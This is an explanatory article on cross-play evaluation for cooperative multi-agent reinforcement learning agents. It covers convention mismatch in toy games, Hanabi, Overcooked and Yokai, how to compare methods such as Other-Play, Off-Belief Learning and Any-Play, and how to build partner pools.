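# Cross-play evaluation: measuring how AI agents perform with different partners

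## What cross-play evaluation measures

Cross-play evaluation tests how well an AI agent works with partners it didn't train with. The evaluator pairs the agent with these partners, lets them play a game and records the score. Most work on the method comes from multi-agent reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which several programs share an environment and learn by trial and error which behaviour earns more reward. In self-play, by contrast, an agent plays with a copy of itself or with the partner it trained with.

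Self-play is the easier test to run and also a common way to train, in which one program controls every player and improves them together. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) note in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* that in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, self-play finds a Nash equilibrium if it converges (a set of strategies from which no player can gain by changing strategy alone) and yields superhuman players of games such as chess, Go and poker. An equilibrium strategy in such a game secures at least the value of the game against any opponent, so the player can safely face strangers. Cooperative games offer no such guarantee, because they often have several equally good equilibria, and one player's strategy from one equilibrium may work very badly with a partner's strategy from another.

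Scores can drop sharply when separately trained agents play together. *Diverse Agents for Ad-Hoc Cooperation in Hanabi* (Canaan, Togelius and colleagues, 2019) cites agents for the card game Hanabi that scored 20 to 22 points out of 25 in self-play but 0 to 5 with one another. *The Convention Gap* (2026), a paper on cooperation between people and AI in the same game, also warns that agents with strong self-play scores often fail with independently trained partners.

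### The cat-or-dog game

*Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) presents a game small enough to work through by hand, and *Any-Play* (Lucas and Allen, 2022) restates it with a curtain. The first player sees a cat or a dog, chosen at random, which the curtain hides from the second player. The first player can leave, which ends the game and gives the pair 1 point, send the message 0, send the message 1, or lift the curtain, which loses 5 points and shows the second player the animal. If the first player stays, the second player either leaves, for half a point, or guesses the animal. A correct guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Both players receive the same reward.

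The messages have no built-in meaning. If both players take 0 to mean "cat" and 1 to mean "dog", they score 10 every time, and the opposite code works just as well. Such a code is a convention, an arbitrary agreement about what actions mean that works only if both players hold it. Self-play training will settle on one of the two codes. The rules favour neither code, so the result depends on the seed, the random starting number of the training run.

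Suppose the second player receives a 1 from a stranger. It can't tell which code the stranger uses, so a guess is right half the time and worth 0 on average. Leaving is better because it earns half a point. A first player who expects a stranger can therefore expect half a point from sending a message, 1 point from leaving at once, and 10 − 5 = 5 points from lifting the curtain. Lifting the curtain is the best policy between strangers, but an agent that maximises its self-play score will never choose it, because a practised pair earns twice as much by using a shared code.

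### The cross-play matrix

A cross-play matrix is a table of results from pairing every agent with every agent, including itself. The rows show the first player and the columns show the second. For example, a matrix might cover four agents from four training runs, where A1 and A2 follow one convention and B1 and B2 follow another.

| First player | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 10 | 10 | −10 | −10 |
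| A2 | 10 | 10 | −10 | −10 |
| B1 | −10 | −10 | 10 | 10 |
| B2 | −10 | −10 | 10 | 10 |

The diagonal, from top left to bottom right, shows the four self-play results, all of which are perfect. The other twelve cells show the ordered pairings of different agents. Four of these pairings are between agents that share a convention, and they score 10. The other eight score −10 because each player confidently misreads the other.

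Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, give the usual formulas for the two averages. Write J(i, j) for the mean score when agent i plays first and agent j second, and let S be the number of agents. Then:

average self-play = (1 / S) × the sum of J(i, i) over all agents

average cross-play = (1 / (S × (S − 1))) × the sum of J(i, j) over all pairs with i ≠ j

Here average self-play is 40 / 4 = 10, and average cross-play is (4 × 10 − 8 × 10) / 12 = −3.33. The cross-play average leaves out the diagonal because including the four self-play games would raise it to 0, offsetting part of the failure with other partners.

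The averages describe the training method that produced the agents. A1's individual results are in its row, which shows one success and two failures with other agents. Lucas and Allen make the point explicit by writing both scores as expected values over all the agents that a training algorithm might generate. A finite matrix is a sample from that larger set, and small samples can mislead. Suppose each run is equally likely to settle on either of the two codes, independently of the other runs. Any two agents then agree half the time, so the method's true cross-play score is 0. Four runs split two against two, as above, in 6 cases out of 16. In another 8 cases they split three against one, and the average is exactly 0. In the remaining 2 cases all four runs agree, and the measured cross-play score is 10 even though the true score is 0.

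The pattern is clearer with more runs. Hu and colleagues trained ten agents by self-play on this game, and about half of the pairings scored +10 and half scored −10. They trained ten more with their own method, which prevents agents from drawing inferences from a partner's past actions. These agents all learned to lift the curtain, and every pairing scored 5. Scores are also uneven in larger games. Wolski and colleagues observed that cross-play scores tend to cluster around several separate values, so they trained each version of their code with eight seeds to capture these clusters.

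The order of play can matter too. Add to the table an agent L that always lifts the curtain when it plays first and, when it plays second, guesses only if it has seen the animal. If L plays first with A1, the curtain goes up, A1 names the animal it sees, and the pair earns 5. (This assumes that A1 can do so; an agent trained purely on messages may hardly ever have practised it.) If A1 plays first, it sends a message, L leaves, and the pair earns half a point. To give the pair a single score, Wolski and colleagues average over the two seats:

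XP(i, j) = ½ × (J(i, j) + J(j, i))

For L and A1 this comes to 2.75. Seat averaging does not change the average over the full matrix, which already contains every pair in both orders. It matters to anyone who compares particular pairs or has run only half the table.

### The gap between self-play and cross-play

The self-play to cross-play gap is the difference between the two averages. According to Wolski and colleagues, researchers usually take a small gap to mean that agents coordinate as well with new partners as with familiar ones, and a large gap to mean that agents rely on arbitrary conventions. This interpretation is correct for the four signalling agents, whose gap is 10 − (−3.33) = 13.33, but it is less reliable when the gap is small.

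| Policy in the cat-or-dog game | Average self-play | Average cross-play | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal by convention, two agents on each side | 10 | −3.33 | 13.33 |
| Always lift the curtain | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Always leave | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Agents that always leave have a perfect gap of zero because the partner makes no difference to their result, but they coordinate with nobody. Training can produce such agents. Hu and colleagues also trained agents to play a best response, meaning the policy with the highest possible result, to a partner that picks one of its three options at random. The average of 0.5, 10 and −10 is about 0.17. A message is therefore worth 0.17, lifting the curtain is worth 0.17 − 5 = −4.83, and leaving is worth 1, so the agents left.

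So researchers should report the cross-play score alongside the gap, and ideally an estimate of the best score that strangers could reach, which is 5 in this game. Another safeguard is to drop incompetent agents first. In their study of the cooperative game Yokai, Wolski and colleagues excluded 11 of 22 versions of their training code because they scored below 5 in self-play. The threshold must be chosen carefully, however. In the cat-or-dog game, a threshold of 3 would remove the agents that leave and keep those that lift the curtain, but a threshold of 6 would keep only the signallers, which are the agents that fail with strangers.

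A small gap may also reflect the game more than the agents. In *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) computed an early version of the matrix, which they called "joint policy correlation", for agents in simple grid worlds. In laser tag, where players score by hitting each other with a beam, pairs that had trained together averaged 30.44 points on the smallest map, and pairs from separate runs averaged 20.03. On a larger map, where each player saw less of the whole, the averages were 20.15 and 5.71. In a game of gathering apples, they were 147.34 and 146.89. Both games used the same training method, so the method does not explain why the gap was so much smaller in apple gathering. Presumably, as Lanctot and colleagues suggest, gathering apples does not require coordination.

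They expressed the gap as a share of the self-play score, which gives a loss of 34 per cent for the first laser tag map and 72 per cent for the larger one. The percentage makes games with different scales easier to compare, but it suits only games without negative scores. Negative scores can push the loss above 100 per cent, as with the four signalling agents, whose loss would be 133 per cent.

Broken agents can produce a large gap between the self-play and cross-play averages even when no conventions clash. One broken agent among S affects 1/S of the diagonal cells but 2/S of the off-diagonal cells, because it spoils both a row and a column. It therefore has twice as much weight in the cross-play average as in the self-play average. Wolski and colleagues had this problem when three of the eight seeds for one version were noticeably weaker than the rest. Those three agents filled 3 of the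 8 diagonal cells and affected 36 of the 56 off-diagonal cells. When estimating uncertainty, Wolski and colleagues therefore used each seed in only one pairing with another seed. Hu and colleagues had earlier addressed the same problem in the Other-Play paper by reporting a second cross-play average that excluded the worst agent.

### Hanabi, Overcooked and the iterated prisoner's dilemma

Most of the evidence about cross-play comes from a handful of games, and three of them recur constantly.

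Hanabi is a cooperative card game for two to five players, who hold their cards facing outwards, so each player sees every hand except their own. The deck has 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and a single 5. The team tries to lay out each colour in order from 1 to 5 and scores a point for every card correctly played, up to 25. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards a card, or uses one of eight shared hint tokens to point out all the cards of one colour or one number in another player's hand. Discarding a card returns a token. The team loses one of its three lives when a player plays a card out of order.

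Hints are scarce, so players give them extra meaning. A hint that a card is green literally means only that, but in a team that gives colour hints only for playable cards, it also means "play it now". Self-play agents take this much further. Hu and colleagues describe an agent that hinted the fifth colour to tell its partner to discard the first card. The partner, from another training run, took the hint as an instruction to play the second card. Scores from different studies should be compared with care, because the rules for losing all three lives differ. In *Off-Belief Learning*, the team's score drops to zero, whereas in the Hanabi competition the team keeps the points it had.

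Overcooked is a cooperative video game set in a shared kitchen. In the simplified research versions, players on a small grid fetch ingredients, cook them in a pot and deliver the dish for a common reward. They have little need for coded messages, but two cooks can still fail by fetching the same item, or by blocking each other in a narrow passage if each expects the other to give way. *OvercookedV2* (2025) describes layouts with two possible recipes, each of which takes three units of a single ingredient. The two ingredients are interchangeable under the rules, like 0 and 1 in the cat-or-dog game. Other features may also be interchangeable, depending on the layout. For example, "up" and "down" are interchangeable in a kitchen whose top half mirrors its bottom half.

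In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, the players no longer share a reward. Two players simultaneously choose to cooperate or defect in each of many rounds. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) give the standard payoffs in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*. Each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. In a single round, defecting scores more whatever the other player does, yet two cooperators do better than two defectors. Repeated rounds let players use strategies that reward and punish each other's earlier choices.

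Each player in a pairing gets its own score in this game, so each cell of the matrix holds the row player's score. The gap between self-play and cross-play scores also means something different here, because the usual interpretation assumes that the players win or lose together. A player that always defects earns 1 point a round with its copy and 5 with a partner that always cooperates. Its cross-play score with such partners is 4 points a round higher than its self-play score, but this doesn't show good coordination.

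### Where the method comes from

Tournaments in which every program plays every other predate the term cross-play by four decades. Around 1980, the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran two for the iterated prisoner's dilemma and invited people to submit strategies as computer programs. As Knight and colleagues recount, the first drew 14 entries and the second 63, and both were won by Tit for Tat, which copies the other player's previous move. Each entry played all the others, a copy of itself, and a program that cooperated at random half the time. In the first tournament, according to *Evolutionary games on graphs*, each game lasted 200 rounds and the whole series ran five times. Axelrod ranked the entries by their average payoff, including games against their own copies. Those games have little effect on the average when there are dozens of entries, unlike in a table of four, and when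 Knight and colleagues reran the second tournament with and without them, the winner was the same.

Axelrod asked how cooperation could arise among players with conflicting interests. Thirty years later, researchers in robotics and software agents turned to a more practical problem, in which teammates share a goal. *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams* (Stone, Kaminka and colleagues, 2010) set out the problem of ad hoc teamwork, in which an agent must work with unfamiliar teammates without any coordination in advance. Until then, teammates had typically practised together or shared a protocol, which the slides for the paper compare to an agreement made in the locker room. Stone and colleagues stress that in an ad hoc team the designer controls only one agent, and other people have programmed the rest. An evaluation therefore tests that one agent, with its teammates as part of the test conditions.

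The Hanabi competition, first held in 2018, tested agents with familiar and unfamiliar partners in separate tracks. In the Mirror track an agent played only with copies of itself, and in the Mixed track it played with seven strategies whose identity the organisers kept secret. Walton-Rivers, Williams and Bartle, in *The 2018 Hanabi competition*, report winning scores of 20.57 in the Mirror track and 13.24 in the Mixed track. These scores come from two variants of one program, and only the Mixed variant tried to work out which kind of partner it had, so the difference between them is not quite a self-play to cross-play gap. In 2019 the organisers kept both tracks and added a third, in which agents could learn about their partners over several games.

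The organisers' detailed results show how much a cross-play score depends on the partners. The winner averaged 13.24 in the Mixed track, with scores ranging from 18.71 with its best partner to 3.48 with a deliberately reckless one. Without that partner and another that the organisers had also built with a flaw, its average would have been 16.92. The organisers also kept in their analysis a program that moved at random. It scored 1.27 with its own copies and 5.12 in the Mixed track, rising to 7.45 in teams of five, where four other players could compensate for its moves. By the formula, this agent is far better with strangers than with itself. Canaan and colleagues imagine a more sensible agent that could show the same pattern because it never gives a hint until another player has given one. Two copies would never exchange hints, though each might do well with partners that hint first.

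The name comes from the 2020 Other-Play paper. Hu and colleagues trained twelve agents with each of several methods, paired agents from the same method for 10,000 games per pair, and called this cross-play. Agents trained with one method scored 23.97 in self-play and 2.52 in cross-play. Hu and colleagues explained the failure with a game simpler than cat-or-dog, in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers and earn points only if they choose the same one. Nine levers pay 1 point and the tenth pays 0.9. Agents trained in self-play settle on one of the nine and earn 1 point, but two agents trained separately match only one time in nine, for an average of 0.11. Strangers should choose the 0.9 lever because it is the only one they can single out without an agreement.

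Hu and colleagues named their setting zero-shot coordination, and it is narrower than ad hoc teamwork. The agents meet once, with no time to learn about each other, and each may assume that the other's designer also prepared it for meeting strangers. In ad hoc teamwork, the partner may be anything, but the agent can usually study it during play. Hu and colleagues still had people in mind. They defended cross-play between seeds as an easy proxy for play with humans, arguing that agents that cannot coordinate with another run of their own code are unlikely to coordinate with agents produced by different code, let alone with a person. This is a good reason to expect agents that fail cross-play to fail with people too. Success in cross-play is much weaker evidence, since another run of the same code is about the most similar new partner an agent could meet.

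## Partners from the same training method and from other methods

A new partner differs least from the agent under test when the developer trains it by running the same code with another random seed. It differs more when someone writes new code for the same training method, or when it is trained with another algorithm and so learns by different rules. Wolski and colleagues point out that researchers have tested methods for zero-shot coordination almost exclusively with partners from other seeds, and sometimes with other network designs.

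Lucas and Allen call the score among agents from one method intra-algorithm cross-play. In the notation used earlier, the score of a method A is:

intra-algorithm cross-play of A = the average of J(a, a′) over agents a and a′ from separate runs of A

This is the cross-play average of the previous section under a more exact name.

### Another seed

Ordinary self-play agents can do worse than a trivial program when their partner was trained the same way from a different random seed. In *A Cooperative Benchmark*, the 2019 announcement of a research platform for Hanabi, ten trained agents fell from over 23 points to 2 or 3 when placed in new pairs, while a simple program that gives hints at random averages 5.1. Researchers have since found several ways to close this gap, and the two best known work differently.

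Other-Play stops a pair from profiting from an arbitrary choice during training. It needs a list of the game's symmetries, which are relabellings that leave the rules unchanged. For Hanabi, Hu and colleagues used the 120 ways of reordering the five colours. In each training game, each player sees the game through its own random relabelling, so one player's red may be the other's blue. The training then looks for the policy π with the highest value of

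the average of J(π, φ(π)) over all relabellings φ

where φ(π) is the same policy with its labels swapped. In the cat-or-dog game, the relabelling swaps the animals for one player in half the games. A code then averages 0, just as it does between strangers, so lifting the curtain is better. In Hanabi, Hu and colleagues added Other-Play to the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), the self-play method whose agents had scored 2.52 in cross-play, and the score rose to 15.32. They also tried a version of SAD with an extra task, predicting whether the cards in one's own hand are playable. There Other-Play raised cross-play from 17.65 to 22.07. Some conventions survive the relabelling, however. If a hint of any colour means "play your fifth card", reordering the colours changes nothing, and one of the SAD agents trained with Other-Play did use colour hints this way.

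Off-Belief Learning, whose agents all lifted the curtain in the cat-or-dog game, stops agents from reading hidden meanings into a partner's moves. Each agent assumes that a fixed policy π₀, usually one that moves at random, made all the past moves, and that everyone will play the new policy π₁ from now on. After observing a history h, it values its position as

V(h) = the average score from continuing with π₁, over the hidden situations that could lie behind h if π₀ had made the past moves

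A random player's hint that a card is green shows only that the card is green. The agent can still give useful hints, because it expects its partner to act sensibly on the facts. Hu and colleagues proved that, for a given π₀ and a given setting for how sharply the agent prefers better moves, there is exactly one π₁, so in theory separate runs produce the same agent and cross-play equals self-play. The resulting Hanabi agents scored 20.92 without any conventions. The method can also run in levels, with each level's policy serving as π₀ for the next. A level-two agent assumes that its partner had level-one reasons for its moves, so if the partner avoids a move that looks good, the agent infers that the partner knows a reason not to make it. This reintroduces conventions, but every run adds the same ones.

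The problem later turned out to have a much simpler solution, at least in Hanabi. Training methods often include an entropy bonus, a reward for keeping the choice of moves unpredictable, so that agents explore. In *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (2025), Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues raised the weight of this bonus in a standard self-play method from 0.01 to 0.05. After training, they made the agents always choose their most probable move. In two-player Hanabi, cross-play scores rose from 15.45 to 24.45, while self-play scores barely changed, from 24.51 to 24.48. In four-player games, cross-play scores rose from 0.31 to 24.10. They also proved, for an idealised form of training, that a large enough bonus leads every run to the same policy, which treats interchangeable options alike.

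That policy may not be good. They showed this with a version of the cat-or-dog game in which lifting the curtain takes away 8 points, so the best result for strangers is 2. With a small bonus, the agents settle on a code. With a bonus large enough to prevent codes, the second player guesses so erratically during training that the first player learns to leave for 1 point instead of lifting the curtain.

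### From Hanabi to Yokai

Hanabi scores have reached 24.45 out of 25, and some deals are impossible to complete, so the game has little room left to show which method is better. In 2020, the best Other-Play agents still lost about 2 points when they changed partners, whereas the high-entropy agents lost 0.03. Researchers might also have been tuning their methods to a single game, a risk *OvercookedV2* had pointed out. *The Yōkai Learning Environment* (Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposed a new test based on the cooperative card game Yokai.

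In Yokai, the players try to group face-down cards by colour. On each turn, a player looks privately at two cards, moves one, and then either turns over a hint card or places one on the table. A hint card can show several colours, and a player may put it on a card of a different colour, whereas Hanabi's rules require every hint to be true. Yokai players must also remember cards that keep moving, and they can end the game before the hints run out. Each unused hint card is worth up to 5 points, so a team can score more by stopping early, but it loses if the colours aren't properly grouped. With two players and nine cards, the theoretical maximum is 20 points, and a team that places every hint correctly and never stops early scores 4.

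Ruhdorfer and colleagues trained twelve agents with each method and let them see the colours of all cards they had already looked at, so that poor memory would not obscure poor coordination. The table lists their results alongside two-player Hanabi scores from Forkel and colleagues and, for Other-Play, from Hu and colleagues.

| Method | Hanabi cross-play | Yokai self-play | Yokai cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|
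| Standard self-play training | 15.45 | 7.5 | 1.6 |
| High-entropy training | 24.45 | 7.5 | 4.1 |
| Other-Play | 22.07 | 6.6 | 4.8 |
| Off-Belief Learning (highest level tested) | 24.30 | 4.8 | 2.5 |

Every method scores lower with new partners in Yokai. Other-Play pairs ended the game early and won in 84 per cent of self-play games, but only 63 per cent of cross-play games. For standard self-play agents, the figure fell from 89 to 18 per cent. Five people who played 25 games averaged 5.7 points without the memory aid, though Ruhdorfer and colleagues offer this only as a rough illustration.

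They also conclude that the ranking of the methods reverses between Hanabi and Yokai. Of the three special methods, high-entropy training comes first and Other-Play last in Hanabi, while Other-Play comes first in Yokai. The Yokai scores support only part of this reversal. Off-Belief Learning clearly falls behind, but Other-Play leads high-entropy training by 0.7 points, and the standard error of the high-entropy score alone is 0.8. A safer conclusion is that near-perfect cross-play in Hanabi doesn't carry over to Yokai.

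Yokai may be too hard in its larger forms. With three players, Other-Play scored 3.0 in self-play and 1.2 in cross-play. With the original sixteen cards, standard agents scored zero even with their own partners, so they had no coordination that a new partner could disrupt. Ruhdorfer and colleagues recommend the nine-card game with the memory aid for now.

### Another implementation

A published method leaves many choices to the programmer. If two companies each built an Other-Play agent from the same paper, they would probably choose different networks and training settings, and those choices might lead to different conventions. Ideally, several teams would write the code independently to test this, but that is very expensive. Wolski and colleagues simulated it by varying their own code and call the result cross-implementation cross-play.

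They trained Other-Play agents for nine-card Yokai. They began with three types of network and two weights for the entropy bonus, and then varied details such as the learning-rate schedule, the initial weights, the number of layers and how heavily the agent discounts later rewards. This gave 176 agents from the 22 implementations mentioned earlier, 11 of which passed the self-play threshold. For two implementations k and m, the score is

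XIXP(k, m) = the average score over all pairs of one agent from k and one agent from m

with each pair playing in both seats. Averaged over all pairs of different implementations, the score was 4.85, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4.75 to 4.94. Agents from different seeds of the same implementation averaged 4.89, with an interval of 4.61 to 5.17. A change of implementation therefore cost almost nothing beyond the cost of a change of seed. Wolski and colleagues conclude that the usual test with other seeds is a reasonable substitute for the more thorough one.

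This result supports the earlier literature, but the evidence is narrow. The study covers one game, one method for zero-shot coordination and one underlying learning algorithm, as Wolski and colleagues acknowledge. They also discarded half of the implementations, which could have affected the result. When Ruhdorfer and colleagues varied the entropy bonus for Other-Play in the same game, the cross-play score was 4.8 at a weight of 0.05 but 1.1 at 0.01. The agents trained at 0.01 scored only 3.3 in self-play, so a self-play threshold of 5 would have removed them. The filter makes sense if every company tests its agent before release, but it limits the result to competent implementations.

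Wolski and colleagues don't list the choice of symmetries for Other-Play among their variations. In Hanabi the obvious symmetries are between colours. In Yokai the whole layout can also be rotated, which a programmer might overlook. Ruhdorfer and colleagues tested the effect of this omission. With colour symmetries alone, self-play rose to 7.6 but cross-play fell from 4.8 to 2.1, because the agents could still agree to collect certain colours in certain places. With rotations alone, cross-play stayed at 4.8. Two teams could follow the same paper faithfully and still choose different symmetries. An agent trained with colour symmetries alone would easily pass the self-play filter, but nobody has yet reported how it would do with a partner trained with both kinds.

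### Another algorithm

Inter-algorithm cross-play pairs agents that learned by different methods. Lucas and Allen gave it a formal definition in *Any-Play*, although the Mixed track of the Hanabi competition had already used the idea. For a method A in a pool of methods:

inter-algorithm cross-play of A = the average of J(a, b) over agents a from A and agents b from the other methods in the pool

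Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026) still use this measure in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*. They define it the same way for Overcooked, except that they average over both seats.

The pool is part of the definition, so scores from different pools can't be compared. It can also favour some methods. If most of the partners come from methods built for zero-shot coordination, then according to Lucas and Allen such methods may have an unfair advantage. They therefore added a second measure, one-sided cross-play, in which only the agent under test comes from a method built for new partners:

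one-sided cross-play of A = the average of J(a, b) over agents a from A and agents b from methods not designed for new partners

The Any-Play method trains an agent with a partner whose style varies between games. At the start of each game, the partner receives a random number that sets how it will play, and the agent tries to work out the number from the partner's moves. Both earn a bonus when the guess is good, so the partner learns styles that are easy to tell apart and the agent learns to adjust to them. Only the agent, not its training partner, takes part in the tests.

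Lucas and Allen collected 104 two-player Hanabi agents from earlier papers and trained 24 more, for a total of 128 agents from nine algorithms. Each of the 16,384 ordered pairings played 2,500 games, for a total of nearly 41 million. In the table, IQL and VDN are two older general-purpose methods, and AUX means that agents had the extra task of predicting their own cards.

| Algorithm | Self-play | Intra-algorithm | Inter-algorithm | One-sided |
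|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | 23.8 | 11.9 | 11.1 | – |
| VDN | 23.8 | 8.1 | 9.2 | – |
| SAD | 23.9 | 4.5 | 7.3 | – |
| SAD + AUX | 24.1 | 17.7 | 13.1 | 5.9 |
| SAD + Other-Play | 23.9 | 15.3 | 12.2 | 5.8 |
| SAD + AUX + Other-Play | 24.1 | 22.1 | 13.1 | 5.6 |
| Off-Belief Learning | 24.2 | 24.2 | 5.2 | 1.0 |
| SAD + Any-Play | 21.6 | 13.5 | 10.3 | 6.4 |
| SAD + AUX + Any-Play | 22.5 | 20.4 | 14.2 | 7.4 |

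Off-Belief Learning has the highest score within its own method, 24.2, and the lowest with other methods. Its agents score well together because they all arrive at the same policy, but as Lucas and Allen observe, nothing guarantees that this policy suits partners who play differently. Self-play partners account for only part of the low score with other methods. An average of 5.2 overall and 1.0 in the one-sided test implies about 8 points with the rest of the pool, which includes the Other-Play and Any-Play agents.

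Other-Play shows a milder version of the same pattern. Adding it to SAD + AUX raised the score with partners from the same method by 4.4 points but left the inter-algorithm score at 13.1. Adding it to plain SAD raised both scores. Any-Play's best version leads on both tests with other methods, but it beats SAD + AUX by only 1.1 points in the inter-algorithm test, and its score of 7.4 out of 25 in the other test is still poor. SAD itself did better with other methods than with its own, so changing the partner's algorithm isn't always a harder test than changing its seed.

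Lucas and Allen also calculated how strongly the measures correlate across algorithms. A correlation of 1 means two measures rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| | Intra-algorithm | Inter-algorithm | One-sided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 0.055 | −0.23 | −0.55 |
| Intra-algorithm | | 0.24 | −0.08 |
| Inter-algorithm | | | 0.89 |

The correlation between intra-algorithm and inter-algorithm scores is only 0.24, but it rises to about 0.95 when recalculated from the published averages without Off-Belief Learning. A single case can dominate these figures because they cover only nine algorithms, and only six in the one-sided column. For the other eight algorithms, cross-play within a method predicted cross-play with other methods very well. The prediction was badly wrong for Off-Belief Learning, with no sign of this in its intra-algorithm score.

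The composition of the pool may explain part of this agreement. Of the 104 earlier agents, 92 build on VDN and 74 on SAD, and all use the same general kind of learning. Lucas and Allen describe this as a potential source of bias, but argue that they needed such agents to compare Any-Play with the best existing methods. They also argue that the bias didn't help Any-Play, which builds on SAD, because SAD scored worse than IQL and VDN even though most agents in the pool build on it. Being unlike most of the pool can't fully explain Off-Belief Learning's score of 5.2, because IQL uses neither SAD nor VDN and still averaged 11.1 with other methods.

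In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Evolving Games*, Hui, Yu and colleagues (2025) later found the same weakness when they paired agents from several methods with 40 Hanabi agents that were not designed to play with new partners. Off-Belief Learning agents scored 23.80 with partners trained by the same method but 3.80 with the 40 agents, below the 7.68 that an ordinary self-play baseline scored with them. Other-Play agents scored 14.94 with partners trained by the same method and 13.48 with the 40 agents.

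The Other-Play result is a reason to be cautious about the one-sided measure, since the closest equivalent in the Any-Play experiment scored 5.8. The scores probably differ partly because Hui and colleagues included SAD + AUX agents among the partners, while Lucas and Allen treated SAD + AUX as a method under test and excluded it from the partners. SAD + AUX agents are easier to play with and rely less on private codes. The two papers use the same name and formula for tests of quite different difficulty. Hui and colleagues concede that no such set of partners can represent all possible strangers, and that the results may be biased.

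Hu and colleagues, who introduced Off-Belief Learning, also report that it played well with three agents it had not trained with. One was trained to imitate human games, and the other two came from different training methods. These results don't contradict the low averages, since an average of 5.2 over more than a hundred partners can include good results with a few of them.

### Whether designers can agree on an algorithm

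Hui and colleagues infer from the score of 3.80 that Off-Belief Learning lacks genuine zero-shot coordination. Its designers could answer that the test is irrelevant because they were trying to solve a different problem.

In the Other-Play paper, Hu and colleagues imagined several companies whose self-driving cars must deal with one another in unforeseen traffic situations. The companies can't coordinate their cars' strategies, so Hu and colleagues asked which learning rule they should all adopt. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) later formalised the problem in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*. As Wolski and colleagues explain, this version assumes that the parties agree only on the algorithm. Under that assumption, cross-play within one method is the right test, since it measures what would happen if everyone adopted the proposed algorithm. Pairing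 Off-Belief agents with SAD agents measures what happens when some parties ignore the proposal. In this scenario, the companies must agree before they know what tasks their agents will face, so they can't just share a finished agent.

Lucas and Allen argue that in practice nothing guarantees that teammates share an algorithm. They cite an experiment in which human Hanabi players strongly disliked an agent that had excellent scores with partners trained by the same algorithm. Hui and colleagues add that agents trained by the same method may have implicit knowledge about each other and so may not be true strangers.

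The relevant score depends on whether an agent's partners follow a common standard. If an industry could set one, the intra-algorithm score of 24.2 would be the relevant score for Off-Belief Learning, and cross-implementation tests would show whether the standard was precise enough. For an agent released among partners that follow no standard, the inter-algorithm scores of 5.2 and 1.0 are more relevant, although they describe one particular pool from 2022. Hu and colleagues also wanted cross-play to stand in for play with people, which is harder to justify if cross-play assumes an agreed algorithm. A researcher who dismisses the low inter-algorithm scores because the partners never adopted the method can't then use the high intra-algorithm score as evidence about human partners, who never adopted it either.

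## Building and choosing the partner pool

The partner pool is the set of partners in an evaluation, together with how often each one plays. Lucas and Allen took most of their Hanabi partners from earlier papers. But to predict how an agent will do with strangers outside the pool, an evaluator needs partners that resemble those strangers, and usually has to build them.

### Sources of partners

*ZSC-Eval* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents a toolkit for testing zero-shot coordination and rates the usual sources of partners, mainly for Overcooked.

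| Partner | Cost | Reproducible | Varied | Unlike the training partners | Like the partners met in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | High | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Imitations of people | Medium | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Self-play agents | Low | Yes | No | No | No |
| Agents trained for new partners | Low | Yes | No | No | No |
| Hand-written bots | High | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Random players | Low | Yes | No | Yes | No |

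People are the obvious test partners for an agent that will work with people, but testing with them is slow and expensive. Wang, Zhang and colleagues recruited 152 participants for their study and paid each about 59 yuan to play 14 one-minute games. A developer can't repeat that after every change to the code. People also play very differently from one another. Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, first tried testing Overcooked agents with human partners, but found it very hard to get a clear signal without huge samples.

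An imitation of a person is a program trained to predict the moves that people made in recorded games. It tends to be reliable only in situations that resemble the recordings, and one odd move may put it in a situation it has never seen. Recordings are also scarce. Knott and colleagues had about 30 usable games for each of their four new kitchens, too few to imitate each player separately, so their imitators differed only in the random seed. *JaxAHT* (2026), a software library for ad hoc teamwork, includes a larger collection of 1,299 games played by 180 people in a food-gathering game.

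Self-play agents require little more than computing time to produce. Researchers also save checkpoints, which are copies of an agent from earlier in its training, to use as weaker partners. Fictitious Co-Play, a widely used training method, builds its whole partner population from agents trained with different random seeds and their checkpoints. These partners vary in skill, but they vary less in style than you would expect from the number of agents. Wang, Zhang and colleagues found that populations from one self-play method learned similar behaviours even when the seeds, settings and network designs differed. Half-trained networks also make different mistakes from human beginners.

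Hand-written bots are easier to interpret because the evaluator knows what each one does. The *JaxAHT* bots for the food-gathering game include one that collects items in a fixed order and one that waits for its partner. For some bots, the programmer can also write the perfect teammate and learn the highest possible score. The table rates such bots as varied, but Wang, Zhang and colleagues warn elsewhere in the paper that they may not be varied enough and are difficult to write for complex games. Random players need no work, but they have no skill to coordinate with.

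In *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control*, Simmons, De Ath and Everson (2026) propose a way to get human-like partners with fewer resources. They train agents under human physical limits in a spacecraft-landing game where one player controls the main engine and the other controls the side thrusters. Each agent sees the screen 80 to 110 milliseconds late, needs another 60 to 80 milliseconds to press a key, and misses small changes in speed and tilt. The exact limits vary between agents.

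In a pilot study, 20 people who played alone pressed the side thrusters 0.94 times a second, compared with 1.62 times for the limited agents and 6.12 for ordinary agents. Across 22 features of play, the limited agents were also closer to people, at a distance of 4.12 compared with 7.41 for ordinary agents. But two random halves of the human group were only about 1.19 apart, so the limited agents were still easy to tell from people. They also failed to reproduce how much people differ in how long they press the main engine.

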